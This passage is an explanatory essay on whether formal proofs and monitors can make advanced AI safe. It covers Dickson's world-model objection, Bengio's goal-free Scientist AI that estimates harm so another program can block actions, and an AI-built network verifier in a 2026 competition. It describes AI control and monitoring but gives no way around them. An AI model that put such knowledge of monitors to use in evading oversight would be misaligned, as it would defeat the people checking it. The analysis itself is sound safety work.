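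Andrew Dickson objected to these proposals in 2024, arguing that a proof about the physical world is only as reliable as the model behind it. Nobody has a model that predicts in detail what a new molecule will do in a human body, or how people will respond to a message. Even with such a model, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. The dangers people fear most from advanced AI involve effects of this kind, so Dickson expects formal proof to do little against them.

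The crosswind example supports Dickson on a small scale, because the proof assumes a limit on how fast the wind changes. A gust that exceeds this limit could push the car off the road, and the theorem would still be true.

Supporters can answer that a world model may be deliberately cautious and doesn't have to predict everything. Engineers already rely on such models for bridges and aircraft, and a monitor can stop the system when an assumption fails. Dalrymple and colleagues describe weaker and stronger versions of each component, so the scheme doesn't depend on a perfect model. This answer is convincing for a narrow task such as controlling a power station, where engineers know which quantities matter. It is much less convincing for an assistant that can send messages to anyone, because no one can list the consequences to be ruled out.

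In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed a less demanding safeguard called Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that would estimate how likely a proposed action is to cause harm. Another program could then block the action if the risk is too high. This approach does not require a complete hand-written world model, but a trained network's estimate is not a proof, and someone still has to define harm.

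The prospects for proofs about ordinary software look better. In December 2025, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann predicted that AI would bring formal verification into common use, because language models were becoming good at writing proofs for proof assistants. A project like seL4 might then need much less than 20 person-years. Kleppmann expected writing the specification to become the main difficulty.

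VNN-COMP provided some evidence for this in 2026. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to build a new network verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. It came second, solving 3,108 problems in the main part of the competition with no wrong answers recorded by the organisers. That record does not prove that Vibecheck is sound. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that another program can check, which would make it matter much less whether a person or a language model had written the verifier. But people had already chosen the properties for all 3,373 problems, so Vibecheck's success does not address Dickson's objection.
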